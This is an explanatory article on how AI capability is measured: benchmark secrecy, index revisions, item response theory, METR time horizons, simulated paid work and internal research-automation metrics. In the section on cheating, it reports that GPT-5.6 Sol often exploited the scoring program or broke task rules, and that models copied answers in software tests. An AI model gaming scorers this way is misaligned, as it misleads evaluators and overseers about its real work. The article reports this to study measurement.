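The main drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check its items. FrontierMath's owner eventually found errors in 42% of the problems, which mathematicians outside the project couldn't have found earlier by reading the test. Owners can release a sample, but those items are then no longer private. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed all 600 published questions.

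Keeping test questions secret also gives an advantage to whoever holds them. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, created FrontierCode 2.0, so it has an interest in how competing systems score on its own test. Funding can create the same problem. LessWrong forum user flying buttress roughly estimated that writing FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and few independent groups can spend that much on one test. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's questions, according to an Epoch AI statement reposted on Lightnews. Epoch AI owns a related collection of unsolved problems, but its *Open Problems* lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far of the programs that check the answers.

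The owner of a private test can reduce these drawbacks without publishing the test. It can let an outside expert audit the items under a confidentiality agreement, and it can name everyone who has had access to them. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files before the first run. When it later retires and releases the items, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the released items are the ones the models answered.

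### Joining the old version to the new one

Artificial Analysis replaced and reweighted the tests in its index between April and September 2026. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell from 54 to 26 over those months, although the model hadn't changed. GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September, so a plot of the two scores would make OpenAI's models appear to have become worse.

Smaller revisions also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some answers and updated one set of tasks. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The top three models had been only 3 points apart in July, so a change of grader could have affected their order.

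The company knew that revisions disrupt comparisons over time, and wrote in September that it had held some back to keep the index stable during major launches. v5 made it much harder to follow models over years. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores, found v5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models he could match, so he shows the old and new scores side by side. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, stopped using the index because v5 had rescored only the newest models.

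Running both versions of a benchmark on the same models for a time makes it possible to compare scores across versions. In the move from v4.1 to v4.3, the four closed models in the table above lost 12 points on average. Adding 12 points to Astra's 53 gives about 65 on the v4.1 scale, where GPT-5.5 had scored 55, so the apparent fall becomes a gain of roughly 10 points. The four losses ranged from 10 to 13 points, so this estimate could easily be off by a point or two.

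The error would be larger for a different kind of model. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 lost 17 points, and a correction based on closed models would understate its old score by 5 points. The overlap should therefore include weak and strong models, and open and closed ones. If their losses differ widely, a single correction is not enough, and the evaluator should report the two series separately. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses a statistical model to place releases from different years on one scale.

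Running the old and new versions of a benchmark together for several months is better than testing models on both for a single day, because it also covers models released after the change. If new models keep improving on the old version but not on the new one, their developers may be optimising for the old questions.

Testing models on both the old and new versions of a benchmark is expensive. IT之家 puts the cost of running Claude Fable 5.1 on v5 at $13.04 per task. But developers eventually withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can run them on the new version.

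## Scales without a fixed maximum: capability indices and time horizons

A withdrawn model's existing scores can place it on the same scale as newer models if enough other models have taken both the old and new tests. Epoch AI's capability index works this way, while METR uses a scale measured in hours of human work. Neither scale has a maximum score, but both still run out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models.

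### Item response theory

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods, developed for exams and psychological tests, that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same answers. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two. Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

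where logistic is the S-shaped curve described earlier, which turns log-odds into a score. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the items differ from one another. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a short range of ability.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 95% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The log-odds of those scores are 2.94 and −1.39, so the model's ability is 2.94 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4.33 units harder. The model's successor scores 98.7% and 50%, which puts its ability 4.33 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's. Its gains of 3.7 points on the easy test and 30 points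 on the hard one both correspond to an increase of 1.39 units in ability.

Once the distance between the tests is known, models that have no test in common can be compared. A model that scored 73% on the easy test is 1 unit above that test's difficulty. Another that scored 30% on the hard test is 0.85 units below that test's difficulty, and so 3.48 units above the easy test's. The second model is therefore about 2.5 units more capable than the first.

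Because the curve flattens near the ceiling, a small change in score on an easy test implies a large change in estimated ability. Scoring one point lower on the easy test would reduce the successor's estimated ability by 0.58 units, compared with only 0.04 units for the hard test. A sensible fitting method therefore gives most weight to tests near the model's level and little to nearly saturated ones.

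### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. The paper fits the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. It leaves out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks together.

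The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same model with larger, more readable numbers.

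The index's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage changes in its value are meaningless. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on the scale in the paper, but it would be only 1% above if Epoch AI added 100 to every value. Targets therefore make sense as differences, such as gaining as much as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.5, but not as percentages, such as "raise the index by 10%".

The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress was roughly linear over time, and the method didn't force this result, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

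To give the units a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58),

and it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, which matches METR's own measurement. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so horizons should double about every four months.

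### What an index inherits from its tests

An index can average out the quirks of individual benchmarks, but it can't remove a fault that raises a score. Suppose a model would score 40% on each of four equally hard tests with a slope of 1, but leaked answers raise one of those scores to 60%. The best single estimate of its capability now fits the average score of 45%, which makes the estimate 0.2 units too high. At the usual rate of progress, the model appears four to five months ahead of its real level. If the same leak affects every new model but none of the older ones, the index records it as progress.

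More benchmarks help only if they have different weaknesses. Nearly all benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark, and developers can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. Ten more coding benchmarks would make the index more precise but no more informative about that work.

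An index may include many benchmarks, but only a few may still distinguish frontier models. If all but two are saturated, the newest models' positions depend almost entirely on those two. Because models have different strengths, the remaining benchmarks can favor some over others. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but not in software, so whether it ranks first could depend on which subject still has an unsaturated test.

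Difficulty estimates are also least certain for the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on a new test, and it is hard to tell from such low scores how far the test is beyond their abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Later scores will correct the error, but doing so can also change the index values of models that nobody has retested. Anyone using an index as a KPI should record the date of the fit with each value and compare models only within the same fit.

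### Choosing items for each model

Item response theory can also make a single test shorter. Questions that a model will almost certainly solve provide little information about its ability, and a nearly saturated test has the same problem. In an adaptive test, the software starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks a next question whose difficulty is close to that estimate. Some school and university admissions exams work this way.

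*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) applied the method to language models. On MMLU, it used a fiftieth of the items and produced scores that were more valid and less noisy than ordinary ones. This could save a lot of money on tests with long tasks, where each run is expensive.

An adaptive test needs a bank of questions whose difficulties have been estimated from earlier models' answers. Those estimates can be wrong for a new kind of model, and leaked questions look easier than they are. If a model solves even the hardest questions in the bank, the test can show only that the model's ability is above the range it measures.

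### How METR measures a time horizon

The units of Epoch AI's index have no meaning outside the index. METR instead ties ability to a familiar quantity, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure after finding that human completion time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

The version METR used for most of 2026, called TH1.1, has 228 tasks related to software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

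1. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and records how long they take.
2. It combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure.
3. It runs the AI model on each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or failure.
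4. It fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*),

where *t* is the human time. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds by *β*. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours, so they halve with every doubling of length. They are 2 to 1 at two hours and even at four hours, which makes four hours the 50% horizon.

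The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or spend a day on it and fail.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. Growth was faster later in that period. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for recent models and reports that Epoch AI's index has also risen faster since 2024.

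### Why the 50% point says little about reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a measure requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

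METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, but it calculates them from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success rates independently. When a model gets better at the longest tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which may lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses a different statistical model and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

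Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the assumed curve. If METR's curve held exactly for Opus 4.5, the two published horizons would imply a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. A simpler assumption is that the model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. With the same 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, this gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, which is more than 30 times as long as the 99% horizon from METR's curve.

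*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) concludes that time-horizon curves can't identify how the risk of failure builds up within a task, but that repeated runs can. A company that needs 99% reliability on half-hour tasks should therefore run many such tasks several times each and count the failures, rather than rely on a time horizon.

### The shortage of long tasks

Measuring a horizon accurately requires both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. By 2026 the best models were failing very few tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solves three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

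METR's time-horizon estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, *How to game the METR plot* quotes a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours is within the interval for Opus 4.6, so that jump alone is no evidence that progress was speeding up, though many people took it as a sign of this.

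Small choices in the analysis also have larger effects when few tasks remain unsolved. A model's failures limit how long its estimated horizon can be, so when it has failed at hardly any tasks, the limit comes largely from the modelling assumptions. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

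METR now excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line, a rule that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also follows in its projections. This keeps the least reliable estimates from affecting the trend, but it also leaves out the newest models, which are usually the ones a decision concerns.

### How cheating changes the estimate

In METR's June 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited the scoring program or broke a task's rules instead of solving the task. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, which would normally take 18 months of progress.

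Treating a cheating run as a failure gives a low estimate, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. When Cursor and Dan and colleagues blocked copied answers in software tests, models still solved about two thirds to three quarters of the tasks whose answers they had copied. Treating cheating as a success gives a high estimate, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out gives a figure in between, but this can still overstate the model's ability if it mostly cheats on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining tasks are easier for it.

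Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants to delegate work should count it as failure, because it would have to redo the work. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should also look at the higher estimates, because a model that can find a way around a scoring program may be able to get around other controls. In either case, the figures of 71 and 270 hours need particular caution, because they extrapolate the curve beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours.

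### How well human time measures difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve whose shape was fitted to the results. They then estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, as in item response theory.

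Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, the curve was close to METR's straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

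To check that their curve was better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every family. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models that are now several years old, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding affects the early part of the chart more than the recent part.

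They also found that repeated runs carry less information than METR's basic statistical model assumes. If every run were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs of one AI model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model ten times on a task it always solves adds very little, so enlarging the suite requires more tasks rather than more runs.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from all the tasks, without converting it into hours, and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The two sets of points were almost identical, so METR's chart seems to be a good record of models' relative ability on these tasks, even where "hours" is a poor name for the unit. The link between human time and difficulty can be much weaker in other fields. METR found a low correlation when it tried the method on questions about videos.

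The human completion times are also flawed. Witkin criticises METR in *Against the METR graph* for relying on a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR also counts only successful attempts when it calculates a task's length. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after ten, METR records the task's length as two hours. METR acknowledges that this biases task lengths downward, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

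ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published on LessWrong on 29 November. The analysis treats each task's human time as an uncertain estimate and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

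If every human completion time is too short by the same factor, every time horizon is too short by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, such an error moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope. With an error of a factor of 2.3, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. If horizons double every four months, the date on which models pass any given horizon would move by almost five months in either direction.

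Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the doubling time. METR may have introduced one by giving harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and METR's public data can't test. If this halved the measured length of the long tasks but left the short tasks accurate, correcting for it would leave GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, raise Opus 4.6's to 24 hours, and shorten the doubling time between them from 4.7 months to 4.1. That change is larger than any in the reanalysis, but it would mean that progress was somewhat faster than METR estimated.

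### METR's update of November 2026

METR created a new task suite, TH2, to address the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the old ones. Some of them test judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding.

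Timing people on such tasks is difficult. If a task takes a skilled engineer three weeks, four attempts take 12 weeks of paid work, and some will fail. Kinniment and colleagues therefore use estimates of difficulty as well as baselining, METR's term for timing people on tasks. The estimates make a longer scale affordable, but they replace some measurements with judgements at the long end, where the newest models are.

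Press accounts give a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new suite. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the four months usually quoted for the old suite. This 10% drop in doubling time is about as large as the change ErnestScribbler's variations made to the old trend, so it isn't good evidence that progress has sped up.

An error in the estimated lengths could easily produce a change of that size. Suppose the horizon appears to double 6.7 times in two years, or once every 3.6 months. If METR's estimates for the newest tasks are twice the true lengths and its times for the older tasks are right, one of those doublings did not happen, and the true doubling time would be 4.2 months. The most useful robustness check for the trend is to refit it without the tasks whose lengths METR estimated.

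Nguyen and Fithian also raise the problem that, in any extension, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. Some three-week tasks may be many one-day tasks in a row, which a model that can do one-day tasks might finish easily. Others may require a single idea that takes a person three weeks to find. A second flat region would make horizons jump for a while, and a steep one would make them stall, even if models kept improving at the same rate.

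Kinniment and colleagues publish diagnostics for the time horizon and several robustness checks alongside the main results. They also report a composite index, MCI, a second measure of the same progress that doesn't have to be expressed in hours. If the time horizon jumps while the composite rises steadily, the likely cause is a range of tasks whose human completion times overstate their difficulty. If both rise together, the change is more likely to be real, but the two measures are not independent, because METR designed both and drew on related tasks.

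### Readings that can serve as indicators

The growth rate over two years or more is the safest figure to take from either scale. It held under every change ErnestScribbler made, and Ho and colleagues' conversion from the Epoch index gives a similar figure from mostly different tests. But it describes only past growth. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. A funder can use the doubling time to say how fast models have improved on checkable tasks, but a plan that depends on the horizon in 2028 should allow for all four curves.

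A horizon in hours is good enough for rough statements, such as that the best models went from minutes to many hours of work between 2023 and 2026, but it is a poor trigger for a decision. If the limit were 16 hours, TH1.1 would have few tasks left near it, and the result could depend on how METR scored cheating. A developer who needs a trigger would do better to name a set of long tasks and how many of them the model must solve. The number of hours also doesn't carry over to ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. METR lists 16 features that make work messy, and its tasks had 3.2 of them on average and never more than 8. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed only 35% of its internal research tasks of four to eight hours.

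For two models released close together, the difference in capability index or time horizon is usually smaller than the error in that difference. Evaluators can compare the models more reliably by pairing their results on each item, as described earlier.

Claims that progress has accelerated need more care than claims about its direction. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose a model family has index values of 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. The gains are 1 and 2, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the values are 0, 1 and 2, and progress looks steady. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and no test score can show which scale is right.

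METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how to use such a reading well. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used a benchmark index kept by Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. METR concluded more cautiously that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it limited this conclusion to well-defined tasks.

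METR thinks the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to a normal rate. Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

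## Measuring outside the benchmark

METR limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-defined tasks because benchmarks contain few tasks of any other kind. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original time-horizon tasks differ from real work. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few require the model to conserve a scarce resource or penalise it for a mistake.

Evaluators can use measures that are progressively less like a benchmark. Simulated paid work is still a test, but its tasks come from real jobs. Companies can record how well AI does the tasks their staff give it, researchers can run controlled trials with people, and economists can study revenue, employment and output. Measures that are less like tests are usually closer to what funders and governments care about, but they take longer, and more factors besides the model can affect the results.

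### Simulated paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, and Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index a month later. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark, which the research firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 companies that supply specialist data.

| Test | Where the tasks come from | What the score counts | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
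| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations, who based them on their own work | Blind comparisons in which experts rate the model's work as equal to or better than a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025); 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 finished freelance projects, including design, animation and data analysis | Projects where reviewers think a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
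| GDPx | Specialists in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology | Success on tasks meant to defeat current models most of the time | 12% (at launch, November 2026) |

In autumn 2025, the same generation of models looked close to professional level on GDPval and nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index, where the top score was 2.5%. Each GDPval task is a single assignment that comes with the files the model needs. The Remote Labor Index requires the model to complete whole freelance projects, which took human freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and often required animation or 3D design software. Neither score estimates the share of paid work that AI could do, and the Remote Labor Index score is too old to describe current models.

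The 12% score on GDPx is low partly because Kan and colleagues sought tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. They also left out industries such as government, real estate and insurance, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero, so the test can't yet rank models in those fields.

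Refusals also lower some scores, because the safety classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. If all 11 fields counted equally, a model that scored 15% in eight fields and was blocked in the other three would average 10.9%, and would rank below a weaker model that scored 12% everywhere. That ranking would help a customer who wants to know which product will do the work, but it would mislead a government that wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards.

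SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and published the results in an article for paying subscribers, so it gains from a benchmark that attracts attention. Its criticism of GDPval is still reasonable. OpenAI designed that test before agents were widely used, so its tasks don't require long, independent work.

Evaluators can run tests of this kind on a new model within days, or within weeks if experts have to grade the output. These tests can also saturate. The best score on GDPval rose by 35 points in about six months, and GPT-6.2 Astra quadrupled the best alignment score on GDPx within weeks of the launch.

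### Work that needs judgement

Some valuable work has no answer key, such as designing AI evaluations or grading philosophical arguments. In its November update, METR asked models to do both, and its researchers scored the evaluations. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. Secondary accounts differ on how useful the evaluations were, so the claim that none was useful needs caution. Zero successes would also prove little if there were only a few attempts, just as zero failures would in a small safety test.

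*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives more detail about a similar test at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree. A model then had to pick the better proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

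Random guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was probably worse than the researchers but may have been only slightly better than chance. The test also rewards agreement with experts, so a model that spotted a good idea they had all missed would lose a point. To find out whether a preference was right, somebody would have to carry out both proposals, which could take months.

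### Real tasks inside organisations

METR has also tried to measure AI performance on real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR calculated from interviews and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

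Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a record set in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimates that people would gain about 4% for $10,000. The agents were better value than people only on small budgets, up to a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300 across models.

This measure gives credit for partial progress and expresses every cost in dollars. But it covers only one project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. If the easy improvements came early in the contest, another 1% improvement would now cost people more than $2,500, and the comparison would understate how well the agents did relative to people.

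OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work cover a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that people had to correct.

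A company can collect such figures every month, but they change with the mix of tasks as well as with the model. If researchers moved a fifth of their requests from launching training runs to monitoring them, the overall success rate would rise by about 9 points even if the agents had not improved.

### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that records like these contradict the time horizons from benchmarks. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from capability indices are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast, so the gap is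 widening.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general programming skill, while a company's estimates are of how long specialists who know the code would take. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. That would leave gaps of about a factor of 3 and a factor of 4. If horizons double every four months, those gaps would close in roughly seven or eight months.

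Another part comes from the projection. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, rather than 33 times, although Mythos Preview is an older model from another company. 80% horizons also depend heavily on the assumed curve, as the discussion of time horizons explained.

Naam's claim about growth depends on the success rate he chose. Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a rough check, if each range of task lengths is treated as a single length at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are less certain because they extrapolate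 well below the two-hour tasks, but they are consistent with Naam's finding.

OpenAI's agents seem to be finishing many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This helps a researcher who checks every result much more than it helps a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

The choice of tasks could hide some improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex work. If the tasks within each length range have become harder, the success rates understate progress. Researchers may also have learned which requests are hopeless and stopped making them, which would make the success rates overstate progress. OpenAI could settle this by running the March and October agents on the same sample of real tasks.

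Naam's evidence is a good reason not to plan staffing around a benchmark horizon, but it is weaker support for the claim that the benchmarks mismeasure the pace of improvement.

### How fast a company's research is moving

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads, with people supervising. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index's main weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

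A rater that is slightly too generous can change the result a great deal. If it credited Claude with leading 90% of the work Claude did lead and 10% of the rest, a true share of 20% would be measured as 26%. A change of rater between February and August could also create part of the rise. Anthropic could check for this by having the same model rate both months and asking people to rate a random sample without knowing the date or the model's answer.

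A share can also rise because the total has changed. If the index counts work by volume, and people lead 100 experiments while Claude leads 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude's share is 26%. People would still be leading as much research as before. For the same reason, a share of 50% would not mean that research had doubled in speed.

Counts of activity have a similar problem. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although agents rarely did high-level planning. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of a researcher there, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but he notes that others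 at METR disagree.

The conclusion is sensitive to that assumption. In a common economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding is half the job, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If the new code is also twice as wordy, the effective increase in code is only fourfold and output doubles. If the code is that wordy and coding is only a quarter of the job, output rises by about 41%.

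### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment gave outsiders a better view of these questions than the company's own figures. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to passages thezvi quoted, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

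The 1.9-fold acceleration described earlier comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae reports that Anthropic previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about this estimate. Taken literally, the estimate means AI added about 0.7 to a pace that rose from 1 to 1.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so the attribution is a judgement about what else could explain the change. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

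There are competing explanations for the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's results also give some reason for caution about the industry as a whole. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index gained 16.4 points in a year, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the best models. The two indices use different benchmarks, so even that difference is uncertain.

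NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about the evidence. Readers can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report of about 100 pages, and it redacted heavily. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in The Indian Express, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

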